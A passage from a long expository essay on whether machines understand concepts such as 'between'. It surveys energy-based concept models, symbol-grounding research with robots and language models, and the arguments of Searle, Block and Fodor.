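A program called a planner controlled the arm by searching for a sequence of movements with a low total score. Mordatch used the energy function as the score, so the planner chose movements that left the scene closer to satisfying the concept. The network needed no further training, so OpenAI says the model could carry out the same task "without retraining in the new environment".

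The network had learned about dots, however, so Mordatch specified by hand which thing in the robot's scene corresponded to which dot. Getting a machine to find such a correspondence for itself is a large, separate problem. The planner worked out the movements, as it would have for any other goal. The model supplied the goal, a measure of how close the scene was to satisfying the concept.

That is a real contribution, because the energy function scores the outcome and leaves open how to reach it. A record of how the dots moved would have been useless to an arm with joints. But the evidence for the transfer consists of a figure and some videos. Mordatch gives no success rate and no comparison with another method, so the demonstration shows that the transfer can work, but not how often. It also tested only performing the concept, and did not test whether the model could watch a robot and report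 whether its gripper was between two objects.

### Later energy-based models

Mordatch's model learned from events in which the relevant objects were already marked. *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (Du, Li and colleagues, including Mordatch, 2021) did without the markings. Its system, COMET, turns a picture into several codes, each of which defines an energy function. Starting from random noise, it runs gradient descent on the sum of the energies, and it is trained to recover the original picture this way. To do this well with separate codes, the system has to divide the picture into parts that can vary separately. On simple scenes of coloured solids, some energies came to represent single objects and others the floor or the lighting. On photographs of faces, they seemed to represent features such as hair colour and expression.

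Adding energies from different pictures produced new combinations. Du and colleagues took four objects from each of two scenes and generated a scene with all eight. They also combined energies from two copies of COMET trained on different sets of pictures, which produced scenes with cubes from one set beside toy trucks from the other. COMET didn't separate the concepts completely, and moving an object sometimes brought the wrong lighting with it. The researchers also had to look at the results to work out what each energy stood for, because COMET had been trained without labels for concepts such as hair or lighting. They did not test whether COMET could identify the concepts in a new picture.

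Du and colleagues also explain why producing an instance can be much harder than checking one. A concept might be defined by a long list of conditions on a set of switches, such as "A is on, or B is on, or C is off", with the energy being the number of conditions broken. Checking a given setting takes one pass through the list, but finding a setting that breaks no conditions can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of switches, if a widely held assumption in computer science is correct. A system could therefore have a perfect energy function for a concept and still be unable to produce an instance in any reasonable time. Dots on a plane don't raise this difficulty, which is partly why recognising carried over to performing so easily in Mordatch's experiment.

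Of these later projects, *Learning to Compose Visual Relations* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing all three abilities. The researchers trained a network to give a low energy to pictures that fit a description such as "a blue cube on top of a red sphere". The network learned from 50,000 pictures of simple solids, each with a description of one relation, and then had to generate pictures that satisfied up to three relations at once. A separate classifier, which was nearly always right about real pictures, judged the results.

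With one relation, 97.8 per cent of the generated pictures were correct. If each relation had failed independently at that rate, about 94 per cent of the pictures with three relations would have been correct, but only 37.6 per cent were. Combining concepts by adding their energies still worked far better than the rival method, which fell from 66.0 to 1.8 per cent. Dai and Du point out that, in general, the arrangements that satisfy every requirement in such a sum may occupy a very small region, which the search may have trouble finding.

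To test recognition, Liu and colleagues gave the network a picture with three descriptions, two true and one false. The two true descriptions meant the same thing, for example that the cabinet stands in front of the couch and that the couch stands behind the cabinet. The network passed if its energies for the two true descriptions were closer together than its energies for a true one and the false one. It passed 74.8 per cent of the time with one relation and 44.9 per cent with three. It also did better than the other systems in the comparison at matching descriptions to pictures of boots, toys and trucks, objects it had never seen in training. This transfer was to new objects, not to a different body, and involved only recognition.

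A transfer between two separately trained models is closer to what Mordatch did with the robot. *ZeroC* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained one model on flat images and another on images of a three-dimensional scene. Both learned to recognise lines and simple relations such as "parallel", but neither was trained on complete letters. The first model then broke down a new shape, such as an E, into lines and relations. It sent only this description to the second model, which added up its own energies for those lines and relations and used the sum to search its own images for the shape.

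The receiving model chose the right shape out of three 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. It would have scored 61.8 per cent with a perfect description, so hardly any of its mistakes came from errors in the description it received, even though the sender got the structure exactly right only 72.7 per cent of the time. The method requires both models to have the same set of parts under the same names. Wu and colleagues arranged this in advance, much as Mordatch had set the correspondence by hand. They tested the models on classifying and locating shapes, but not on drawing them.

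Researchers have also used energy functions with real robots. In *Energy-based Models are Zero-Shot Planners for Compositional Scene Rearrangement*, Gkanatsios, Jain and colleagues (2023) translated an instruction into a set of energies, one for each spatial relation, and used gradient descent on their sum to find an arrangement of objects for a robot to build. Their method did much better than the language-model planners available in 2023 on long instructions that combined several relations.

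The work on inferring a concept from a few demonstrations also has a successor, *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024). It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise step by step. Dai and Du treat diffusion models as relatives of energy-based models because what diffusion models learn corresponds to the gradient of an energy. The 2024 method trains the model on many labelled behaviours, then freezes it. Given three to five demonstrations of something new, it searches for the code that would make the frozen model most likely to produce them, as Mordatch's model searched for w.

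In a flat world with three objects, the method had learned only "right of" and "above", each for one pair of objects at a time. From a few examples it then learned new relations, such as "diagonal to", and produced correct arrangements 82 per cent of the time on average. Describing the new relation in words instead produced correct arrangements only 20 per cent of the time. The method did worst at placing three objects around a circle, with 44 per cent correct, probably because this was so unlike anything in its training.

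The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm that had learned to push an object across a table and to lift objects onto raised surfaces. Its new task was to push an object along the top of a book. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time with the code inferred from demonstrations, compared with 15 per cent with the old code for pushing, which often made it push the book instead. Unlike Mordatch's demonstration, this experiment included a success rate and a comparison, but it used the same robot throughout. The researchers did not test recognition, although the method would allow it. A researcher could show the frozen model new clips, measure how well the inferred code accounts for each one, and check whether clips of an object sliding along a book score better than clips of a sliding book.

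## The view that understanding needs a body

When Mordatch moved an energy function from dots to a robot arm, he had to specify by hand which thing in the robot's scene each dot stood for. Some philosophers and roboticists think that a machine must itself connect symbols to the things they refer to. On their view, "between" means something to people because they have seen gaps, reached into them and squeezed through them. A machine that had only handled symbols might use the word correctly without connecting it to anything in the world.

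### Round and round in a dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he compares it to learning the meanings of words from a dictionary alone. Suppose someone who knows no English looks up "between" and finds "in the space that separates two things". She looks up "separate" and finds "to stand between". However many words she looks up, she finds only more words. To learn what they mean, she has to know what some of them refer to from experience outside the dictionary.

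Harnad suggested starting a machine's vocabulary with words for categories its sensors can pick out, and building the rest from those. He doubted that attaching a camera to a finished language program would be enough, because he expected senses and symbols to work only as a single system.

Turing's imitation game tests only how well a candidate exchanges messages, but people also recognise things, pick them up and move them about. Harnad therefore proposed the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must do everything people can do in the world of objects and other people, so well that a person can't tell it from a human. The candidate would have to be a robot, although Harnad did not think it should fail for looking like one.

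One of Harnad's reasons was that language probably depends on abilities such as finding one's way about and handling things. Many species have these abilities without language, but he knew of none that had language without them. He also found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it had never encountered any. Language models have since weakened this argument. They talk coherently about hammers and cups, and one of them often passed for a human in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Harnad can still say that the models get their grounding from the people who wrote the text, but that is different from claiming that they could not talk sensibly without a body.

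Another reason comes from Searle's Chinese room, where a man does all of a language program's work by hand and understands no Chinese. Harnad asks what would happen if the machine also had to see. If the man receives only the output of its camera, he is doing just part of the machine's job, so his failure to see anything doesn't show that the machine can't see. If he looks at the objects directly, he is doing the whole job, and he sees them. Searle's argument therefore fails against a machine with senses. This doesn't prove that such a machine understands, and Harnad accepts that no test, including his own, can guarantee that a body has a mind.

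Harnad would have objected to testing "between" on its own. He likens success in a small artificial world to a law of motion that fits only some motions of some objects. Any number of wrong laws could do that, and most would fail elsewhere. The more of what people do a machine has to account for, the fewer wrong ways of doing it remain. The look-up table for three objects on a small grid illustrates his point, since it would always give the right answer but be no help with a real cup. But a robot that handled cups perfectly and couldn't tell a joke would fail the Total Turing Test, and the failure wouldn't show whether the robot understood "between".

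### Hammers and verbs

Deb Roy, who built talking robots at the MIT Media Laboratory, set a more modest standard. Roy (2002) argues in *Learning Visually Grounded Words and Syntax of Natural Spoken Language* that a machine that understands the concept of a hammer must be able to recognise one when it perceives it and know what it is for, because otherwise the word "hammer" means something only to the people watching the machine.

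Roy also had an engineering reason for wanting grounded machines. Designers who write concepts into a machine as symbols rely on their intuitions about how their own minds work, and those intuitions may be wrong. Mistaken intuitions do little harm in chess, which people invented, but are riskier with physical objects such as hammers. If a machine learns from raw sensor data, gravity and light help shape its concepts, whatever its designers believe. Roy thought grounding was necessary for human-like concepts but did not claim it was sufficient.

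Roy's program CELL learned words from recordings of six mothers playing with their babies, paired with pictures of the toys. It looked for stretches of sound that recurred alongside similar shapes, and kept only the pairs that occurred together more often than chance would explain. A mother might say "yeah" several times while holding a toy dog, but the link between "yeah" and dogs was too weak for CELL to keep, while the link between "shoe" and shoes was strong. When Roy took away the pictures, the program's accuracy at finding words in the speech fell by more than half. So the pictures helped CELL even with working out where words begin and end, a task that seems linguistic.

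Understanding a verb takes more than linking it to pictures. Roy's (2005) review, *Grounding words in perception and action*, describes two systems that dealt with "pick up", one in terms of seeing the action and the other in terms of performing it. Jeffrey Siskind's program watched videos of hands and blocks and recognised a sequence of events: the table supports the block, the hand touches it, the hand becomes attached to it, and then the hand supports it. David Bailey and colleagues treated a verb as a control program for a simulated arm, with settings such as force and direction. "Push" and "shove" used the same program with different settings.

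People use "pick up" both for actions they see and for actions they perform, so Roy wanted to combine the systems for perceiving and acting. He thought a designer could either keep separate structures for the two and connect them, or find one representation that served both purposes. He left this as future work. Mordatch's energy function later used a single representation, though for dots, which are much easier to model than hands.

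Roy's robot Ripley was an arm with a camera that handed people things when they asked. *Ripley, Hand Me the Cup!* (Roy, Hsiao and colleagues) describes how it turned spoken commands into actions suited to the situation. For Ripley, a verb was a control program, and "heavy" was an expectation about what the arm would sense when it lifted something. A ball was a bundle of expected properties, such as roundness, at a particular place, together with the actions that could move it. Ripley could therefore distinguish "ball" from "round", because a ball is something that can be picked up, while a program that only looks at pictures has no way to tell them apart. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) calls these bundles schemas and treats them as beliefs that connect to the world through a cycle of acting and perceiving.

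Roy also gives an example that challenges any purely geometrical account of words like "between". A robot vacuum cleaner told to "clean behind the couch" should go to one place, and perhaps to another if told to "hide behind the couch", because what counts as "behind" depends on what the robot is trying to do. This is a good reason to connect spatial words with purposes. It is less clearly a reason to think that understanding them requires a body, since someone could learn from books that hiding means keeping out of sight.

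### A word the robots had not met

Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont asked whether the shape of a robot's body affects how well it can connect words with actions. In *Word2vec to behavior*, Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots on a handful of commands and then gave them a new one. The robots received each command as a word vector, a list of numbers that the program word2vec had computed from the words that appear near the command in a large amount of text. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, "halt" and "stop" score 0.61, while "forward" and "stop" score 0.13. These scores are only a rough guide to meaning. Opposites tend to appear in similar sentences, so "forward" and "backward" score 0.42, higher than "stop" and "suspend" at 0.38.

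The six commands were "forward", "backward", "stop", "halt", "cease" and "suspend". In each run, the researchers held back one of the four words for stopping and trained a robot on the other five commands. The robot's small control network received each command as a vector, one number at a time. The researchers then disconnected the word input, and the robot moved for 25 simulated seconds, guided by whatever the network had retained and by its sensors if it had any. It scored highly if it travelled in the right direction or, after a stopping word, ended up close to where it began. A program modelled on evolution kept the best controllers and randomly changed them over 6,000 generations. The researchers then tested the robot on the word they had held back.

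Three of the five training commands were to stay still, so the robot could have passed by moving only when it received one of the two vectors it had memorised for moving. To check for this, Matthews and colleagues trained other robots on vectors whose numbers had been randomly reordered, so that "halt" no longer resembled "stop". A robot that stood still by default would do just as well with these vectors.

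The researchers tried six bodies: a four-legged robot, a pair of hinged cylinders, and four versions of a ball with a pendulum inside. They ran each body a hundred times with real vectors and a hundred times with shuffled ones. With four bodies, the robots trained on real vectors moved less in response to the unfamiliar stopping word than those trained on shuffled ones. With the other two, the real vectors gave no reliable advantage.

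Even so, with every body except the four-legged one, the robots moved more in response to the new stopping word than to the ones they had trained on. Matthews and colleagues accept that the robots "did not completely understand" the command. They also retrained the four-legged robot with two commands for each of the three tasks, so that stopping was no longer the most common instruction. With shuffled vectors, it now moved almost as much in response to the new stopping word as to commands to move. With real vectors, it showed no statistically significant increase in movement compared with the stopping words it knew. They also transferred twelve controllers to a physical four-legged robot. Some made it move differently for different commands, but overall the behaviour did not transfer.

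These results show that some bodies make it easier to connect words with actions. They don't show that a machine needs a body to have a concept, because every robot in the experiment had a body. The information that made the new word usable, its resemblance to the other words for stopping, came entirely from text, and training supplied the action to perform in response.

### A crowd that wanted robots to jump

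In that experiment the researchers wrote the scoring rules, whereas an earlier Vermont project left the judging to the public. Anetsberger and Bongard (2016), in *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*, streamed simulated robots on the video site Twitch for 22 days in 2015. Viewers voted on what the robots should do and typed whether each one was obeying. In total, 424 people took part. "Jump" won the vote 385 times, and the runner-up, "walk forward", won 58 times.

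A computer chose the speed and range of each joint's swing at random, so the robots' movements were not aimed at jumping, and more than three-quarters of the attempts under "jump" drew only disapproval. Anetsberger and Bongard later replayed 1,712 of these attempts with touch sensors on the robots' body segments. They trained a small network on half the attempts to predict the viewers' verdicts from the touch readings, and tested it on the other half. It predicted the verdicts better than networks with random connections did, and its predictions fitted the real verdicts better than they fitted shuffled verdicts.

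Anetsberger and Bongard counted this as grounding the word "jump". By their standard, a robot has grounded a word if it can predict how people who understand the word will respond to what the robot does. Of the three tests, this is a narrow form of recognising, since the network judged only the robots' own movements.

The network probably did not learn what jumping is. Robots that spent less time touching the floor won more approval, so a network could do fairly well by predicting approval whenever contact was low. Anetsberger and Bongard say they don't know whether it did this or found some subtler pattern. The network's small size makes a simple pattern of contact more likely than a full account of jumping. For the simpler robot, it had one connection from each of three touch sensors and one from its output back to itself, so training could adjust only four numbers. These are enough to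 keep a running count of contacts that gives less weight to older ones, but they seem too few to represent a crouch, a push, a flight and a landing.

A robot that falls off a ledge or is picked up also stops touching the floor, but it isn't jumping. If the network predicted approval in both cases, it would have learned a cue that usually goes with jumping. Another test would be to train a robot to earn the highest predicted approval, much as Mordatch's planner used the energy function as a goal, and then ask new viewers what the robot was doing.

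In *Crowd grounding*, a sequel, Matthews and Bongard let the public guide the evolution of the robots' bodies as well as their controllers. Robots that viewers had judged under popular commands were more likely to respond similarly to similar commands. The researchers could not tell whether the crowd had picked commands that suited the robots or had favoured robots that behaved consistently.

### People who cannot see or act

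People whose bodies lack some ability often still have the concepts that go with it, which they ought to lack if understanding depends on the body. A person who has never been able to walk can tell a jump from a fall and explain the difference. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight had colour concepts similar to those of sighted people. They had presumably learned much of what they knew about red from what others said about it.

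Harnad replies that sight is only one of the senses. Someone can lose it and keep a mind, but he doubts that anyone could lose every sense and still have a mind. Xu and colleagues note that blind people have touch and inner sensations, which overlap with what others learn by looking. This is a fair defence, but it weakens the view, because if no particular sense or movement is necessary for a concept, a machine might understand it with very little of a body, perhaps only a camera.

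Matthews and colleagues cite brain scans in which people lying still and listening to stories showed heightened activity in the areas that control movement. This fits the idea that we understand "kick" partly by preparing to kick. But the activity might be a side effect, just as the word "lemon" may make a person's mouth water even though saliva is not part of the word's meaning.

Apraxia helps to separate these possibilities. People with this disorder, which often follows a stroke, lose skilled movements although they are not paralysed. Neuropsychologists have described patients who could no longer use a tool such as a hammer properly but still recognised what other people were doing with one. The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok argues from such cases against a popular theory about mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when it performs an action and when it sees another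 perform it. According to that theory, we understand an action by running our own motor program for it. Hickok argues that damage to the program should then destroy the understanding, but these patients still understood actions they could no longer perform properly.

Across groups of patients, performing and recognising tend to decline together, so the two may share some mechanisms. Roy noticed that his two designs for verbs, the bridge and the single representation, matched rival theories of how the brain handles performing and recognising. The bridge better fits patients who can perform but not recognise, or the reverse.

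Unlike people born blind, who never had sight, the patients with apraxia had working hands for most of their lives. They show that someone can keep a concept after losing the ability to act on it, but not that someone could acquire it without ever having acted. People who have lacked an ability from birth are much better evidence on that second question.

### French's questions

The psychologist Robert French agreed that the body shapes the mind but thought Harnad's test was unnecessary. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argues that an interrogator can find out about a candidate's body by typing questions to it. The interrogator might ask whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a newly mown lawn, or how good "Flugly" is as a name for a glamorous film star or for a teddy bear. Another question is whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a cup of cold water over the head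 or like a foot waking up after being asleep. People answer such questions easily and mostly alike, without knowing why. French's interrogator would first put a long list of them to a sample of the public, then identify the machine as the candidate whose answers were further from the average.

Some of his questions are small experiments. In one, he has the candidates press their hands together with the two middle fingers folded down, then try to separate the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers won't part, a limitation that someone designing a robot hand would have no reason to build in.

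French concluded that only something with a human life and a nearly human body could pass a rigorous Turing test. He meant this as a criticism of the test. He admitted that many intelligent people would fail it too, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities. He imagined someone born with eyes on his knees, who would give himself away on questions about long trousers and falling off bicycles. His argument therefore supports the claim that passing for an average human needs a human body, but not the broader claim that understanding needs one.

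Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, soon challenged even this claim in practice by answering some of French's questions with word counts from a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, Turney took the pages that mentioned both "teddy" and "bear" and counted those with a word beginning with "Flu" close to "bear". There were 421 out of 508,833, compared with 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. Turney then converted the results to a scale from one to ten. "Flugly" scored 1 for the actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for the bear, the same order that French had given.

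Many of those 421 bears were presumably called Fluffy, which is a large part of French's own explanation of why the name suits a bear. The method may therefore have found the right association in a very different way. Turney also had to turn each question into a search by hand, which took considerable human understanding. But the experiment showed that text contains traces of judgements that French thought only a lifetime of experience could supply.

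### How much of the senses is in the text

Psychologists have since run a survey much like French's, on a far larger scale. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four language models from 2022 and 2023 and compared their ratings with people's for about 4,400 words. They also used ratings that aren't about particular senses or movements, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is.

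Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| | Other ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst where the grounding view predicts. OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, and the advantage of these models over the same companies' text-only models was larger on scales closely connected with sight. The connection with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement for the OpenAI models and about 26 per cent for the Google models. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would have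 improved results on scales connected with sight in particular.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. The models may need bodily experience, or people may write less about how they move. If the second explanation is right, the models may need more text about movement instead.

Later studies suggest that text contains more information about the senses than those models revealed. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected similar ratings from Mandarin speakers and used simple statistics to predict them from purely linguistic data. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings had an average correlation of 0.623 with an earlier set of human ratings of some of the same words.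 The two figures cover different sets of words, and the statistical method had human ratings to learn from, so they don't show that text predicts the ratings as well as a second group of people would. But the result does mean that much of what people report about their senses is reflected in how they use words.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on human sensorimotor ratings of about 2,400 English words. Before this training, the model's ratings of other words correlated weakly with people's, and for sight the correlation was slightly negative. Afterwards, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales and lowest for taste, at 0.56, although the model had acquired no new senses. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses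 also brought its English ratings of movement somewhat closer to people's.

The model may already have had most of the information and needed to learn how to report it. But training on the same kind of material in question-and-answer form did little or nothing to improve the model's ratings. If the training had deepened its understanding of what things feel like, some of the benefit should have appeared in both formats. The model may mostly have learned how people fill in this questionnaire.

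The test format also mattered with much newer models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract concepts such as justice. When the models rated words on given scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. When they listed whatever properties came to mind, no model scored above 0.38, while people scored above 0.9. The models listed more associated words than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but were not reliably better at listing properties.

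So the models can judge how a concept relates to feeling or movement when asked, but they don't bring it up the way people do. A supporter of grounding will say this is because their knowledge is second-hand. It could equally be a habit of style that the models learned from being trained to give helpful answers. Chlapanis and colleagues allow that overlapping training may explain why the models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

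### What would settle the dispute

All these studies measure how closely a model resembles the average person, and French made the same complaint about the Turing test. Someone born blind might rate the look of a flower differently from the Lancaster volunteers, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what a flower is. A model could match the volunteers' ratings perfectly and still be unable to pick a flower out of a vase. Tasks with right and wrong answers would be better evidence. For example, a machine could search an unfamiliar shed for something to drive in a nail with if there is no hammer, or work out whether a chair will fit between two tables if somebody tilts it.

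The most informative comparison would use two machines trained on the same text, one of which had also spent a long time sensing and moving objects. Researchers would give both the same new tasks, including some with a robot arm that neither had used. If the text-only machine did as well, bodily experience would not be necessary for the concepts involved. If it kept failing tasks the other could do, even after training on more text, that would give the grounding view support it now lacks.

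The text-only machine would need a way to control the arm, but training it to do so would give it the experience it is meant to lack. A separate planner like Mordatch's could avoid this problem, because the machine would only have to specify the outcome. The machine would also need a written description of the scene that didn't reveal the answer. Researchers would probably have to train a text-only machine specially, since many leading models are now trained on pictures and some also control robots.

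A text-only machine that passed the tests would refute Harnad's expectation that language depends on other abilities and Roy's claim that human-like concepts require grounding. It would not persuade someone who thinks the meaning of "hammer" includes what it feels like to swing one. On that view, a machine that feels nothing lacks the concept, however well it chooses tools and even if it has an arm.

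## The view that behaviour cannot settle the matter

The philosophers John Searle, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor all conclude that doing the right things is different from understanding. Searle's argument applies to every kind of computer program, and he thought that giving a computer an arm would bring it no closer to understanding. Block's argument is narrower and concerns machines that have memorised their answers. Fodor's is about what it is to have a concept at all, for people as much as for machines.

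### The Chinese room

Searle wrote about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story doesn't mention it. The program could give answers of this kind, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

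In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines doing a computer program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to pass some back. He doesn't know it, but the characters coming in are a story and questions about it, and the ones he returns are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

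In a test of "between", someone could likewise describe three cups in Chinese, ask which one is between the others, and get the right answer from a man who doesn't know the question is about cups.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

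Searle's answer depends on the questionable assumption that the man must understand anything that a system inside him understands. A laptop can simulate an older computer, and the simulated machine can open files that none of the laptop's own programs can read. Perhaps a memorised program could likewise understand something that the man doesn't. Searle is right that this needs an argument, and that pointing to the system's good answers assumes what is in dispute. But the man could truthfully report that he doesn't understand Chinese even if the system did.

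Another reply, which Searle heard at Yale, is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle thinks this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, since it adds a causal connection with the world. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know that either. He might set a red cup down between two blue ones without knowing that there is a cup, or an arm. If he is right, a robot could pass tests of performing and recognising, and its program could go on to pass in another body, without any understanding anywhere. (Harnad, who objects that the man is now doing only part of the robot's work, accepts Searle's conclusion in *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2012) only for systems that do nothing but compute.)

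Searle accepts behaviour as good evidence that an unknown machine has a mind. If a robot behaved like a human being over a wide range of situations, he writes, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour, he would no longer count it as evidence.

This view sets a computer's starting odds of understanding at zero, so a test result that multiplies the odds by thirty still leaves them at zero. Anyone who gives programs even a small chance of understanding can still learn from the tests. The Chinese room argument would have to be very strong to justify starting at exactly zero, and it probably isn't, because the reply about the whole system leaves enough doubt.

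### A table with every answer in it

Block claims in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour involves no intelligence. He does not object to programs as such, and he thinks that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent.

Ned Block imagines a team that writes out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After each further sentence from the interrogator, it picks from the conversations that match everything typed so far. For a longer test, the team would write longer conversations.

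Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly but needs to know almost nothing about chess. In the same way, somebody on the team thought of every joke the machine makes.

Blockhead is the same machine with a body. Block thinks such a machine is possible because an intelligent creature's senses could, like a camera, distinguish only a limited number of patterns, so it could sense only a finite number of things in an hour. The look-up table could make a robot push cups into gaps and pick out cups that are already in them, and another table could do the same for a different robot. In principle, then, a machine using look-up tables could pass tests of performing, recognising and transferring a concept.

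A table for fifty exchanges would not fit in the observable universe, and even a much shorter conversation would need an impossibly large one. Block assumes there are roughly 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he admits is partly arbitrary. A conversation of ten such sentences could then go in (10^15)^10 = 10^150 ways. If the team stored only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, only the interrogator's five sentences would multiply the possibilities, but the table would still have (10^15)^5 = 10^75 entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and one more question would take the table to 10^90 entries.

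A table-lookup program would have to cover far more possible remarks if their length could vary more. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) estimates that an interrogator allowed up to 500 characters of mostly common words could open with about 3.3 × 10^367 different remarks.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that this makes no practical difference. If a large enough memorising machine can't exist, a machine that passes a long enough test must be doing something other than memorising. Shieber first calculated that a memorising machine as big as the universe could keep up a conversation for less than a minute. He later took into account how fast information can travel as well as how much fits in a given space, which reduced the limit to a few seconds (*In Support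 of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). He concludes that Block's machine is no reason to deny that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is sufficient.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine that replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but we can describe such a machine without contradiction. This is a good argument against that definition, and against any claim that passing a test guarantees understanding. For someone who wants to know whether an actual robot understands "between", however, a lookup table is just one possible explanation of the robot's success, and physics rules it out if the test is open-ended.

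McDermott disputes Block's verdict on the machine itself. He argues that the table might have been made by automatically computing in advance all the answers of a program that models a mind, as programmers sometimes do to save time. In that case, he thinks we should credit the table with whatever we would credit to the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Shieber's reply is more useful for testing because it doesn't depend on intuitions about a machine that could never exist.

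A complete lookup table is still feasible for a small test, such as one with three objects on a grid, and a partial table can do well on a larger test if the questions resemble its entries. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements and answers 83 per cent of a set of questions correctly. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and answers only 76 per cent correctly.

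The table would count as understanding falling better if we judged by score alone. But if its entries cover only whole seconds, it can't give the distance fallen in 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 30.6 metres.

### "Triangular" and "three-sided"

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor begins his attack on the sorting-and-inferring thesis by asking what it means to sort triangles. It might mean only that the triangles end up in one pile and everything else in another. But every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, and vice versa, so anyone who can sort triangular shapes in this sense can also sort three-sided ones. The two concepts are still different, because one is about angles and the other is about sides. A child could know that a shape has three sides without ever having thought about its corners.

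Sorting might instead mean putting the triangles together *as triangles*. This separates the two concepts, but a person who thinks of shapes as triangles must already have the concept of a triangle, so the ability to sort this way can't explain what it is to have the concept.

Adding inferences seems to help distinguish "three-sided" from "triangular", because "it has sides" follows more directly from the first. Fodor thinks this is still circular, since people can't draw inferences with a concept they don't have. He also doubts that anyone can say in a principled way which inferences belong to the concept of a triangle and which just depend on what people happen to know about triangles.

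The same difficulty arises with "between". Whenever a red cup is between two blue cups in a row, the blue cups are on opposite sides of the red one. A machine that sorts arrangements by one of these descriptions will produce the same piles as a machine that uses the other. Asking a machine to move the cups, or giving it another body, won't show which description it uses, because any push that makes one true also makes the other true.

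Defenders of the ability view can reply that Fodor assumes the act of thinking of something as a triangle without explaining it. He would say that it involves a mental representation of triangles, but Ryle and Dummett would ask what makes somebody able to use that representation. If the answer is another ability, then abilities are more basic than representations. This doesn't refute Fodor, but it leaves his account with much the same gap as the ability view.

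Another, more practical reply is that two machines that sort shapes into the same piles may still make different mistakes, which are evidence of a difference in how they work. If someone puts a coin over each corner of a triangle, a machine that counts corners will probably get it wrong, while one that counts sides can still get it right. Fodor can accept this, because he disputes the claim that understanding *consists in* the abilities. Doctors likewise have good reason to use thermometers, even though a fever doesn't consist in a thermometer reading.

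### Changing what is inside

If Block is right that how a machine produces its answers matters, the next step is to examine that process. This is easier with an artificial neural network than with a brain, because researchers can record everything that happens in the network and alter any part of it.

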